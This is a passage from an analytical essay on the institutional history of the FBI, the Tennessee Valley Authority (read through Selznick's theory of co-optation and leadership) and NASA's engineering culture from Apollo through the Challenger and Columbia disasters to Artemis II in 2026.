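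It is less clear how much useful information the bureau lost. GAO's *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977), a review by Congress's audit office, found that only 10 of 319 sampled cases had given advance warning of planned violence, helped solve a related crime or led to items apparently meant for criminal use. But the director of the Secret Service testified in 1979 that his agency was receiving only about 40 per cent of the information it had once got from the FBI, and that the quality had fallen. Both could be true, since bodyguards may use a file to plan a president's visit even if it never helps solve a crime.

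In 1979 the Carter administration proposed a statutory charter for the FBI's criminal and domestic security work. Civil liberties groups thought it gave agents too much freedom and some conservatives thought it gave them too little, and neither house voted on it. Levi's rules therefore remained, in the words of a memo by the Justice Department official Hank Habicht, "purely Attorney General documents". His successors could change them without asking Congress, just as Bonaparte had created the bureau without asking it. William French Smith loosened the rules in 1983, and John Ashcroft loosened them again in 2002. In 2008 Michael Mukasey let agents begin some inquiries without any factual basis for suspecting a particular person.

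### The turn to intelligence after 2001

The terrorist attacks of September 2001 exposed another of Hoover's legacies. The FBI organized its work around cases that might end in court, and agents earned promotion through arrests and convictions. In 2000 it had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism, according to the 9/11 Commission. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools, but no manager at headquarters saw his memo before the attacks. The memo described no crime to prosecute yet, and nobody was clearly responsible for connecting it with reports from other offices.

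Robert Mueller, who had become director a week before the September 11 attacks, moved hundreds of agents to counterterrorism, hired many more analysts and put an intelligence group in every field office. The analysts struggled for status in offices run by agents, who carried guns and made arrests. In 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general found that some analysts were still doing clerical work. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed the slow change on the bureau's decentralized structure, its career incentives and a culture that valued catching criminals over preventing attacks.

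The reforms of 1976 probably did as much as Hoover to make the bureau's culture case-based. Hoover hired lawyers and gave Congress yearly totals of convictions, but he also ran a huge domestic intelligence programme for 35 years. When the Levi guidelines required a link to crime, the bureau moved most domestic security work from its Intelligence Division to the division that handled ordinary criminal cases. By 2001 few agents had ever done the kind of domestic intelligence work that Hoover's men did, and older colleagues could tell them that such work had ended in lawsuits and prosecutions.

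Hearn's undergraduate thesis, *The Bureaucratic Politics of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2019), proposes that the bureau receives more discretion whenever the country's situation becomes more uncertain. This pattern fits the expansions of 1917, 1936 and 2001, and explains their timing better than the bureau's founding does. The lack of a charter had more effect on how each expansion happened than on when, because officials could usually begin with an order and leave any statute until later.

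### The ten-year term since 2017

Only Robert Mueller has served the full ten-year term as FBI director, and Congress extended it by two years in 2011. President Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 after an internal report accused him of misusing government travel. In May 2017 President Donald Trump dismissed James Comey, who had served less than four years and was overseeing an investigation into links between Trump's campaign and Russia. The dismissal hurt Trump, because the Justice Department then appointed Mueller as special counsel to continue the investigation. But the Senate confirmed Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, by 92 votes to 5.

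Wray had more than two years left in his term when the newly re-elected Trump announced in November 2024 that he would replace him with Kash Patel. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) called this a breach of the norm of non-political directors and urged senators to remember why Congress had created the term. Wray resigned before Trump could dismiss him. The Senate confirmed Patel, whom Fox News' *Kash Patel* (2026) describes as a longtime Trump ally, by 51 votes to 49. The senators of 1974 had expected their successors to refuse such a nominee, but the threat of refusal deters a president only if enough senators from his own party will vote against him.

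Patel was still director in late 2026, but his deputies kept changing. Dan Bongino, a podcaster with no previous FBI experience, left as deputy director around the start of the year. His co-deputy Andrew Bailey, a former attorney general of Missouri, left in September (Walker, 2026, *Kash Patel's FBI loses another top official*). Chris Raia, a career agent who had replaced Bongino, was due to retire in December. The New Republic's *No One Wants to Work With Kash Patel* (2026), which is openly hostile to him, reports that the bureau has lost at least 1,500 special agents since Trump returned to office, mostly through firings, forced layoffs and buyouts.

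In February 2026 the bureau fired at least 10 employees who had worked on the investigation into classified documents at Trump's Florida home. Independent en Español's *Nueva salida en el FBI* reports that Patel accused them of using the FBI as a political weapon, which they deny, and that they sued him in October. The ten-year term had only ever protected the director, and only weakly. Below that level, Hoover's arrangements still favour whoever is in charge. The law still exempts every FBI position from the competitive civil service, and most agents who are not veterans cannot appeal a dismissal to the board that hears other federal employees' cases. Hoover had used that freedom to remove political appointees.

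## The Tennessee Valley Authority and Selznick's theory of leadership

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a federal corporation that manages the Tennessee River and supplies electricity to more than 10 million people in seven south-eastern states. It began in 1933 with three directors who had equal votes and different ideas about its purpose, whereas Hoover ran the FBI alone for 48 years. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the TVA a decade after it began. He concluded that one of its most damaging choices had looked like a minor administrative matter, and he later developed a general theory of how leaders shape an organization's character.

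### A corporation with many purposes

During the First World War the government began building a dam and two nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to supply explosives. Senator George Norris of Nebraska spent the 1920s trying to put them to public use, and two presidents vetoed his bills. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a larger project, and the act he signed in May 1933 covered the whole Tennessee River basin.

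Congress made the TVA a corporation outside the existing departments, so it could own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. The president appointed three directors for staggered nine-year terms, with the Senate's consent. The law, as reproduced in DocsTeach's *Tennessee Valley Authority Act* (1933), barred them from holding a financial interest in power companies or fertilizer makers. They also had to "profess a belief in the feasibility and wisdom of this Act", an unusual requirement presumably meant to keep opponents of public power off the board.

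The TVA's founding statute let the directors hire staff without following the civil service laws, but it also banned political tests and required them to appoint on merit. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee wanted the jobs for patronage. According to TIME's *TVA's Triumph*, he tried for years to get them and failed.

The act directed the TVA to improve navigation, control floods, replant forests, make fertilizer, and help develop the valley's farms and industries. It also allowed the TVA to sell surplus electricity, with preference for public bodies and cooperatives. Congress did not rank these purposes, so a director could treat almost any of them as the main one.

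### Three directors

Roosevelt chose Arthur Morgan as chairman. Morgan was a self-taught engineer who had built flood-control dams in Ohio and then run Antioch College. He hoped to develop planned communities and small cooperative industries throughout the valley. Roosevelt appointed the other two directors largely on his advice. Harcourt Morgan, who was no relation, was an agricultural scientist and president of the University of Tennessee. David Lilienthal, a 33-year-old lawyer, had regulated utilities in Wisconsin.

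In August 1933, the board divided the work among its members, as Harcourt Morgan and Lilienthal had urged. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, took dam-building and most of the social planning, Harcourt Morgan took farming and fertilizer, and Lilienthal took electricity and legal affairs. Harcourt Morgan and Lilienthal generally supported each other's programmes, which gave them a majority against the chairman.

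Arthur Morgan and Lilienthal fought mainly over electricity. Morgan wanted to agree on territories with the private utilities and compare public and private power within a limited area. Lilienthal distrusted the companies and signed up towns as fast as he could. In 1936 Morgan tried to stop Lilienthal's reappointment, but Roosevelt reappointed him. Morgan then publicly accused his colleagues of dishonesty. In March 1938 Roosevelt called all three directors to the White House and asked for proof. Morgan refused to give it to anyone but Congress, and Roosevelt dismissed him. A majority of a congressional committee later cleared the other two directors.

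Morgan sued, arguing that the act let only Congress remove a director, except in cases of political hiring. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 1940. Lilienthal's side had also won the argument over electricity in 1939, when the TVA bought the main private power company in Tennessee.

### Selznick and the farm programme

Selznick came to the TVA's headquarters in Knoxville in 1942 as a graduate student and spent about a year reading files and interviewing staff there and in the field. His book, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), focuses on the farm programme and does not assess the agency as a whole. He arrived years after the main decisions, so he had to infer the directors' motives partly from documents and officials' memories.

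The TVA made experimental phosphate fertilizer at Muscle Shoals. It paid the land-grant colleges, the public universities that taught agriculture in each state, to take the fertilizer to farmers through their existing county agents, rather than hiring its own advisers. The agents picked farmers who would try the fertilizer and let neighbours see the results. Harcourt Morgan had led one of these colleges, and many of the TVA's agricultural staff came from them. The colleges thought well of the arrangement. Their appraisal, Ball's *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley*, lists "mutual advantages" among its subjects.

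Selznick saw the arrangement as co-optation, in which an organization lets outsiders into its decisions to ward off a threat to its stability or survival. He distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, an organization gives outsiders visible positions or administrative chores but keeps the real decisions for itself. This makes it look legitimate and helps it reach the public. The TVA did this with the county soil associations, whose farmer committees helped distribute fertilizer while the county agents made most of the choices. In informal co-optation, the organization shares its decisions with outsiders who are already powerful, usually without saying so. The TVA did this with the colleges and their close ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which represented mainly the better-off farmers.

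Selznick traced the colleges' influence beyond fertilizer to the TVA's land purchases. At its first large reservoir, behind Norris Dam, the TVA bought a wide belt of land around the water for forests, recreation and erosion control. The agricultural staff objected to taking so much farmland out of private hands. At later reservoirs the agency bought little more land than it needed for the water, against the wishes of its foresters and planners.

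The agricultural staff also opposed the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that lent money to poor farmers and tenants and supervised how they used it. The Farm Bureau wanted to abolish the agency, whose advisers worked outside the county agent system. The agency was less radical than its enemies claimed. *As You Sow*, a study of New Deal farm policy, argues that the agency aimed to "rehabilitate" poor families by changing their habits and was never devoted to giving land to the landless.

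Poor farmers gained little from the fertilizer programme, because the county agents preferred landowners who could afford to take part and keep records. The TVA worked with the white land-grant colleges and left out the Black ones, so Black farmers had hardly any say in the programme. The agreement with the colleges cannot be the only reason for this exclusion, because the TVA also kept Black families out of Norris, the model town it built for its dam workers, which the colleges did not run.

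### The grass-roots doctrine

TVA leaders justified the arrangement with what they called the grass-roots approach. Lilienthal defended it in *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944), arguing that a federal agency should make its decisions in the region it serves and work through local institutions.

The doctrine protected the TVA from critics in the South and in the federal government. Southerners who feared domination by Washington could see that local colleges ran the farm programme. When Interior Secretary Harold Ickes tried to absorb the TVA into his department, its leaders could argue that the move would destroy the agency's close ties to the valley. The colleges and the Farm Bureau had their own reasons to defend the agency in Congress.

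The TVA's promise to work through local institutions also limited what it could do. Its leaders could hardly bypass the colleges to reach tenant farmers, who had no comparable institution of their own. Selznick thought that vague terms such as "the people" kept the staff from seeing that they had chosen to work with the colleges rather than the tenants.

The bargain probably helped the TVA survive. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012) summarizes Selznick's view that the farm alliance gave the agency powerful supporters and enough time to develop its electricity programme. In return, the TVA defended relatively prosperous farmers and opposed conservation policies it had been founded to promote. This differs from regulatory capture because the TVA did not regulate the colleges. Selznick also found no sign that the power programme had yielded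 to the private utilities, which fought it in court throughout the 1930s.

### Leadership in Administration

Selznick turned these findings into a theory in *Leadership in Administration* (1957). The book distinguishes an organization, which he called "an expendable tool", from an institution, which people value for its own sake. Most real bodies are partly both. A warehouse rental company is close to a pure organization, since its owners would replace it with a cheaper one, while a university is closer to an institution.

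An organization becomes an institution as people infuse it with value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Staff take pride in its methods, and outsiders come to see it as standing for something. Both groups will therefore resist closing it, even when another body could do the work. It may also acquire a distinctive competence, something it does especially well because of its history, staff and commitments. A rival cannot easily copy this competence by hiring a few experts. The competence can also be a handicap, since staff trained to do one thing very well may be bad at the next thing Congress asks for.

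Selznick argued that leaders should leave routine decisions to managers and concentrate on critical ones. Routine decisions solve problems within the organization's existing aims. Critical decisions change those aims or the organization's ability to pursue them, and include whom to recruit, how to train them and which outside groups to depend on. In his view, leaders have to define a realistic mission, build it into the structure and staff, protect it from outside pressure and settle conflicts between internal factions. Critical decisions are most frequent in an organization's early years, when little is fixed, but Selznick did not confine them to the founding, so he gave later leaders somewhat more scope than Wilson did.

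The agreement with the land-grant colleges shows how easily leaders can mistake a critical decision for a routine one. It made administrative sense because the colleges already had agents in every county, and a separate TVA service would have duplicated them at great expense. But it committed the TVA to one group of farmers and gave that group's allies positions inside the agency. The distinctive competence in farming stayed with the colleges, so the TVA would have struggled to take the programme back. Lilienthal, by contrast, hired his own engineers and lawyers for the electricity programme, and the TVA developed expertise that no local body could match.

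According to Selznick's theory, the board could have paid the colleges to distribute fertilizer while keeping them out of land policy. It could also have reserved some of the money for tenants and the Black colleges. This might not have worked, because Southern Democrats held many of the most powerful posts in Congress and could have cut the TVA's budget long before it had enough electricity customers to defend it.

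### Fatalism and conflict

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner attacked Selznick's work on the TVA in a 1955 essay, *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy*. He thought it belonged to a pessimistic tradition that treats the defeat of democratic ideals as almost inevitable in large organizations. He argued that such theories appeal to readers who are already pessimistic, and that their proponents look for constraints and overlook cases where people overcome them. If organizations constantly produce pressure towards rule by a few, he reasoned, their members also constantly resist it, and a fair account would study both.

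*Leadership in Administration* partly answers the charge of fatalism. Besharov and Khurana read it as Selznick's attempt to show how leaders can withstand the pressures he had found at the TVA and meet technical demands without giving up their values. The TVA's success with public power is a better reply than anything in the theory. But Selznick says little in the book about when to expect leaders to succeed, so a reader can credit them whenever an agency keeps its ideals and blame outside pressure whenever it loses them.

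Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) criticizes Selznick's history of the TVA. It traces the agency from its origins as a munitions plant to its consolidation as the country's largest electric utility, and explains its development through New Deal conflicts, networks of political allies and "ruthless domination". Selznick often wrote as though the TVA as a whole had adapted to a threatening environment, whereas Colignon attributes its policies to struggles that particular people won and others lost.

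The timing of the farm agreement supports Colignon. Harcourt Morgan wanted to work through the colleges from the start, before the TVA knew much about which enemies it needed to placate. He had spent his career in that system and might have made the same choice for an agency that faced no threat. In Selznick's defence, his book describes the agricultural staff as a faction that fought other TVA officials, and co-optation can occur without a united board. Selznick explains the effects of the agreement more convincingly than he shows that a need for security caused it.

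### After the turn to power

Generating electricity gradually became the TVA's main work. Wartime factories and the government's uranium plants needed far more power than the dams could supply, and by the mid-1950s the agency was generating most of its electricity from coal. Although it was supposed to restore damaged land, it became a major buyer of coal from strip mines, which tore up hillsides in Appalachia. In 1959 Congress let it sell bonds to build power plants, on condition that it repay them from electricity revenue. It began building nuclear reactors in the 1960s. The fertilizer work shrank, and Congress stopped funding the non-power programmes at the end of the 1990s.

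The legal form lasted much longer than the farm alliance. The three-member board was still in the U.S. Code in 2003, but a 2004 law replaced it with a nine-member board and put a chief executive in charge of daily operations. The chief executive still hires without regard to civil service laws. New directors no longer have to believe in the original act, but they must affirm their support for the agency's missions, including low-cost power and environmental stewardship.

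The TVA still controls floods and keeps the river navigable. But it receives no taxpayer money and gets virtually all its revenue from electricity, according to the agency's own description in Thunder 1320's *TVA Sets Multiple All‑Time Power Demand Records During Historic September Heat Dome*. This gives its managers a strong reason to put power first, whatever the founders wanted.

Selznick's idea that people come to value an institution for itself may help explain why the TVA is still public. When President Barack Obama's 2013 budget proposed considering a sale of the TVA, Republican politicians from Tennessee objected, although their party usually favours private business. But the TVA's customers also feared higher bills, so they may have cared only about the price of electricity.

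### The board in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Donald Trump removed TVA director Michelle Moore without publicly giving a reason. Rutherford Source's *TVA CEO Don Moul Announces Plans To Retire* recounts this without naming her. Trump soon dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch, and then Beth Geer, leaving three directors on a board that needs five to make major decisions. The 1940 ruling against Arthur Morgan had established that a president could remove TVA directors for reasons the act did not list.

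The Senate confirmed four of Trump's nominees to the TVA board on 18 December, according to T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors*. Two of them had served on the boards of local public utilities in the valley. Their presence on the board gives the TVA's customers a say in its decisions, but it isn't co-optation in Selznick's sense, because the president, not the agency, chose them.

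In February 2026, the new board reversed the agency's energy plans. WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026) reports that directors cancelled plans to close the two largest coal plants, at Kingston and Cumberland City, and removed references to renewable energy and diversity policies from the agency's plan. They also agreed to supply power to the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center called the coal plants unreliable and expensive. A TVA spokesman replied that the agency had to meet fast-growing demand and would keep its existing renewable sources.

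The agency's management also changed. Trump had told the board to cap top salaries at $500,000, but Rutherford Source reports that chief executive Don Moul's package was worth $1.2 million a year before bonuses. In April 2026 Moul announced that he would retire on 1 July (News Channel 5, *TVA CEO Don Moul announces retirement effective July 1*). The board replaced him with Mike Skaggs, a veteran of the TVA's nuclear programme, at first temporarily and from November permanently (Everett, 2026, *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*). The chair, Mitch Graves, praised Skaggs for focusing on energy, environmental stewardship and economic development, all of which have roots in the 1933 mandate.

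Appointments to the board remain contentious. *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026) reports that four of Trump's nominees gave money to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other Republicans while the Senate was considering them. The board may lose its quorum again. WIVK's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) reports that Arthur Graham and Bobby Klein, whose terms have expired, can stay only until 3 January 2027. Their departure would leave four directors. Trump has nominated Graham for another term and Lee Beaman for Klein's seat, but by early November the Senate committee had not scheduled a hearing for either nominee. Without a quorum, the TVA could continue routine work and approved programmes, but the board could not change the agency's direction.

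## NASA from the 1958 Space Act to the shuttle disasters

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) runs the civilian space programme of the United States. Most of its first engineers came from laboratories that the government had built up over decades, so the agency started with settled habits. It landed astronauts on the Moon eleven years later. It later lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts, and both times investigators blamed its management as well as its hardware. Scholars disagree about whether NASA's early culture had decayed by then or had itself contributed to the accidents.

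### What the Space Act settled

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American officials considered giving the space programme to the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission, a private contractor or a new science department. According to Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration*, President Dwight Eisenhower preferred a civilian agency because he wanted American satellites to pass over other countries, which was easier to justify if the programme was peaceful, and because he was uneasy about the growing power of the military and its suppliers. In March 1958 his advisers recommended building the agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government body that had done research on aircraft since 1915.

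The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which Eisenhower signed in July 1958, put civilian space activity under a single administrator and left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. It also required NASA to provide "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work. NASA launched its astronauts in front of television cameras, while the Soviet Union usually announced its flights only once they were under way.

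The act's aims were much looser. It directed NASA to expand knowledge of the atmosphere and space and to keep the United States a leader in the field, but set no destination or deadline. President John F. Kennedy set both in May 1961, when he proposed what became the agency's most famous mission, landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

In *NASA's First 50 Years*, a collection the agency published, Robert MacGregor argues that legislators designed NASA with the Atomic Energy Commission in mind. Both agencies put an entire technology under civilian control and relied on scattered, fairly independent laboratories. The resemblance fits Stinchcombe's view that organizations take their form from the period when they are founded. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, had also served on the commission.

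### Inherited habits and imported methods

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with nearly 8,000 employees from NACA. Like the Environmental Protection Agency later, it began by merging existing offices. In 1960 it took over more than 5,000 civil servants from the Army's missile agency in Alabama, including Wernher von Braun's German rocket engineers. At the end of that year, NACA's old laboratories and von Braun's centre, now the Marshall Space Flight Center, employed 82 per cent of NASA's staff.

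NACA's engineers did most of their research themselves and expected other engineers to judge it. Many did not think of themselves as federal bureaucrats. Von Braun's team preferred to build and test its own hardware, as the Army had long done in its arsenals, and improved its rockets in small steps. Kraemer concludes that these groups all valued technical judgement above political skill.

Glennan did not want NASA to build everything itself. He shared Eisenhower's preference for private business, and companies already had most of the country's experience with missiles and fast aircraft. Contracts also spread money around the country, which gave members of Congress a reason to support the programme. Throughout its history, NASA has spent 80 to 90 per cent of its budget on contractors and outside suppliers. By 1965 the agency had 34,300 employees, while 376,700 people worked on its contracts.

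NASA's early staff supervised contractors closely, stationing representatives in factories and questioning the work in detail. A member of von Braun's team compared the relationship to that between a professor and a student, which made sense only while NASA's engineers knew more than the companies did.

Apollo, the Moon programme, was harder to manage because it was so large. The first six Ranger probes to the Moon failed, and Gemini, which prepared astronauts for Apollo, ran well over budget. James Webb, who succeeded Glennan in 1961, brought in managers from the Air Force's ballistic missile programme. One was General Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman missile project and became Apollo's director.

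About four dozen Air Force managers came to NASA to enforce systems management, a method that gave one office control over a project's cost, schedule and design changes. An engineer who wanted to alter a part first had to show how the change would affect everything connected to it. Many NASA engineers resented the managers. George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, also overruled von Braun's team on testing. The team wanted to fly the Saturn V Moon rocket one stage at a time, but Mueller ordered the first flight to be made with all three stages working, and it succeeded in November 1967.

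According to ASK Magazine (2013), NASA's management journal, systems engineering and related innovations cut failure rates for robotic spacecraft from about 50 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. Von Braun's rockets had been very reliable without systems engineering, perhaps because his core team had worked together since the 1930s and needed fewer formal procedures to coordinate. NASA reached the Moon with a culture partly adopted from the Air Force, over the objections of many of its original staff.

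### McCurdy's account of the early culture

The political scientist Howard McCurdy argued in *The decay of NASA's technical culture* (1989) that NASA's early culture had produced very reliable spacecraft and that pressures since 1970 had weakened that culture. He developed the argument in his 1993 book *Inside NASA*. In his account, early engineers maintained their skills by doing some of the research, design and testing themselves. They tested hardware exhaustively because they did not trust a component until they had seen it work with the parts around it. They also accepted that new machines would fail, and a review of the book in ASK Magazine notes that they deliberately looked for situations in which failure could occur.

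McCurdy thought NASA lost much of this as it aged. Budgets shrank after Apollo, paperwork grew and engineers had less hands-on work. Managers also became more averse to risk.

McCurdy surveyed NASA employees in 1988, and the agency's history office repeated the survey in 2006 with similar results. Employees still believed that NASA was an exceptional organization that recruited exceptional people. But McCurdy's *Lessons from the Past* reports that in 2006 professional staff agreed by six to one that NASA had turned over too much basic engineering and science to contractors.

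A separate survey in 1990 found similar discontent. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Maintaining the Program Balance* (1991) drew on replies from 1,567 of the more than 2,200 NASA scientists and engineers surveyed, all in two salary grades. Only 22.5 per cent agreed that the agency's technical capabilities were as strong as in the past, and 65.7 per cent said the public would be best served if NASA contracted out less of its technical work.

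These answers show what employees believed, but they are weak evidence about the 1960s. Most people in the lower grade had been at NASA for five years or less, so they were repeating what older colleagues had told them. The older respondents had chosen to stay, and NASA employees had an interest in keeping work away from contractors. McCurdy found that the educational and social backgrounds of NASA's professional staff did not support their belief that the agency recruited exceptional people.

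Staffing records are better evidence of decline. Between 1987 and 1990 the number of scientists and engineers working for NASA's support contractors at least doubled, to about 13,000, while the number employed by NASA itself changed little. At all but one centre, a smaller share of NASA's own scientists and engineers worked on research, design, testing and evaluation in 1990 than in 1980. NASA had always spent most of its money on contracts, but companies were now also doing work that NASA staff had previously done, such as writing technical requirements and monitoring other companies. The records begin in 1972, however, so they cannot show how far the agency had declined since Apollo.

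McCurdy also looked at 23 low-cost NASA missions from 1992 to 2005. All the projects that kept to NASA's historic practices succeeded, while half of those that broke with at least two of these practices failed. The pattern supports his argument, but the sample is small, and he judged each project's practices after its outcome was known.

### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The company Morton Thiokol made the boosters under Marshall's supervision.

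Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They found more damage in later years, but NASA and Thiokol judged the risk acceptable each time. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers saw that gas had blown past some of the seals. That July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that a failed joint could destroy a shuttle and its crew.

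In a teleconference the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised Marshall managers not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. The managers challenged the evidence, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees and the engineers could not say exactly how much worse the cold would make the problem. During a break that Thiokol requested, a senior executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. The Marshall managers did not tell the officials with final authority over the launch about the dispute.

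President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to investigate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reviews the commission's findings and quotes its complaint that NASA had made Thiokol "prove that it was not safe to launch, rather than proving it was safe". The commission also found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had tested the joint adequately. It criticized the pressure to launch more often, a "silent" safety system and Marshall's tendency to keep problems to itself.

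In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that over several years engineers and managers had come to treat signs of danger as normal, which she called the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found some, they calculated how much the seal could withstand, and later flights with less damage than that seemed to confirm that the design was safe. Each new problem looked like a small change because they compared it with the previous flight instead of the original design. NASA's many layers and separate offices also kept most people from seeing the whole pattern, which Vaughan called "structural secrecy".

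In Vaughan's account, the teleconference looks less reckless. NASA's engineers had learned to distrust arguments without numbers, and Thiokol's engineers could not quantify their worry. The Marshall managers questioned the contractor hard, as von Braun's team had always done. In earlier years Marshall had used such questions to make companies show that their hardware was safe, but that night its managers required Thiokol to show that the hardware was dangerous.

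Vaughan's theory is better at explaining past decisions than at guiding new ones. Engineers accept small anomalies in almost every complex machine, and the theory offers no way to tell in advance which will be fatal. Her focus on culture can also make individuals seem less responsible than they were, since the Marshall managers knew that engineers had objected and chose not to pass the objections on.

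### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and resumed flights in September 1988. It moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters and created a safety office there, but each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The shuttles flew 87 missions over the next fourteen years.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. NASA's design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but it had done so on many flights, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Three months earlier, a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit another shuttle's booster, and managers had let flights continue. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they did not have sufficient engineering justification for that decision.

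While Columbia was in orbit, the engineers assessing the debris strike wanted pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, and NASA staff made three separate requests for them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the effort when she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers could not justify asking for pictures without first showing that the wing was damaged, which they needed the pictures to do. They had to rely on a computer model designed for much smaller pieces of debris. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

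The Columbia board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". It traced that culture to the Apollo years but also cited more recent causes. The shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had outsourced some safety oversight. Managers were under pressure to deliver part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. The board doubted that Congress and the White House had provided enough money to fly safely.

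According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the board report's chapter on history as a cause of the accident, so the report does not independently confirm her theory. The sequence of events still supports it, because NASA's managers knew what had happened to Challenger and accepted a growing risk in much the same way.

### The culture surveys

In February 2004 NASA hired the consulting firm Behavioral Science Technology (BST) to assess and help change its culture. BST's survey reached 8,350 employees, according to Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004), or about 45 per cent of the agency's civil servants. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) compares their answers with those from 222 other organizations. NASA ranked in the 98th percentile for willingness to raise safety problems with co-workers, but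 only in the 62nd for reporting them to superiors. It ranked in the 46th for how well employees felt the organization supported them. The astronaut James Wetherbee told Government Executive that people feared losing influence or being moved to another job, and traced this fear to NASA's "can-do spirit".

BST also compared employees by length of service. Those with more than 35 years at NASA, who had joined before 1970, gave higher scores than most of their colleagues. Employees with less than five years' service also gave relatively high scores. The Apollo years may have left a healthier culture among the veterans, but that would not explain the newer employees' scores. The differences were small. On how much NASA valued safety, the veterans averaged 4.01 out of 5, and the other groups between 3.84 and 3.96.

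BST then coached managers at two NASA centres and in two divisions of a third. When it repeated the survey there in September 2004, every score had improved, according to ISHN's *NASA's safety culture* (2005), an account sympathetic to the firm. Scores rose more among managers than among their staff. BST was evaluating its own work under a contract worth up to $10 million, and the results could not separate the effect of its coaching from the effects of everything else NASA was doing after the accident.

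NASA ended the contract in June 2005, before the training had reached most employees. Michael Griffin had become administrator that April. ISHN's *NASA pulls plug on culture change contract* (2005) quotes his spokesman saying "a lot of these things we can do in-house".

The history office's 2006 survey asked whether employees could rely on managers to be honest, to take problems up the chain of command and to help them get their jobs done. Brade (2007), in *NASA GSFC Internal Memo*, reports that all three questions drew few positive answers and many negative ones. NASA surveyed its civil servants again in 2007, and 5,408 of 18,152 replied. SpaceRef's *2007 NASA Culture Survey Report* (2008) records that senior managers decided the agency still had to improve open communication and support for staff. The questions had changed since 2004, so the surveys cannot show whether the culture had improved,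 but employees still had the same complaints.

### Decay or inheritance?

McCurdy's decay theory best explains the lack of testing before Challenger, since the early engineers routinely tested parts until they understood them. But their record also included the six lost Rangers and a fire that killed three Apollo astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, when the culture McCurdy admired was supposedly at its strongest.

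Some of the habits behind the shuttle accidents also dated from NASA's early years. Most of Marshall's first staff came from the Army's missile agency with their own way of working, which may help explain why Marshall's managers kept problems to themselves in 1986. NASA's insistence on numbers came from its early engineers. Apollo's success left employees with an image of NASA as a "perfect place", and the Columbia board believed this image kept them from seeing the agency's faults.

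The most convincing explanation is that NASA's beliefs outlasted the practices that had once justified them. In the 1960s managers could demand hard data because engineers had the money and staff to run the tests. Managers demanded the same proof in 1986 from engineers who had not run the tests, and in 2003 from engineers who could not get images of the shuttle. NASA remained confident even though it had lost some of what Selznick called an organization's distinctive competence.

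People can do dangerous work without hiding bad news. The Columbia board compared NASA with the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, whose first head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, had required staff to report problems. Managers there still encouraged minority opinions, which suggests that a founder's habits can last and can make an organization safer. The comparison is rough because the Navy operated many similar reactors, while NASA had a handful of experimental shuttles.

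### Artemis and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

NASA found another anomaly in Artemis, its current Moon programme, after an uncrewed Orion capsule returned from the Moon in December 2022. Charred material had broken off the capsule's heat shield in more than 100 places. Engineers reproduced the damage on the ground, and in December 2024 NASA announced that gas trapped inside the material had caused it. Managers kept the same type of shield for Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, but changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, argued that NASA still did not understand the problem well enough.

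Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II and returned safely in April 2026. NASA handled the heat shield better than the O-rings or the foam, because it delayed the flight and investigated the cause before accepting the risk. But the safe landing doesn't prove Camarda wrong, since shuttles had returned safely many times with damaged seals or after foam strikes.

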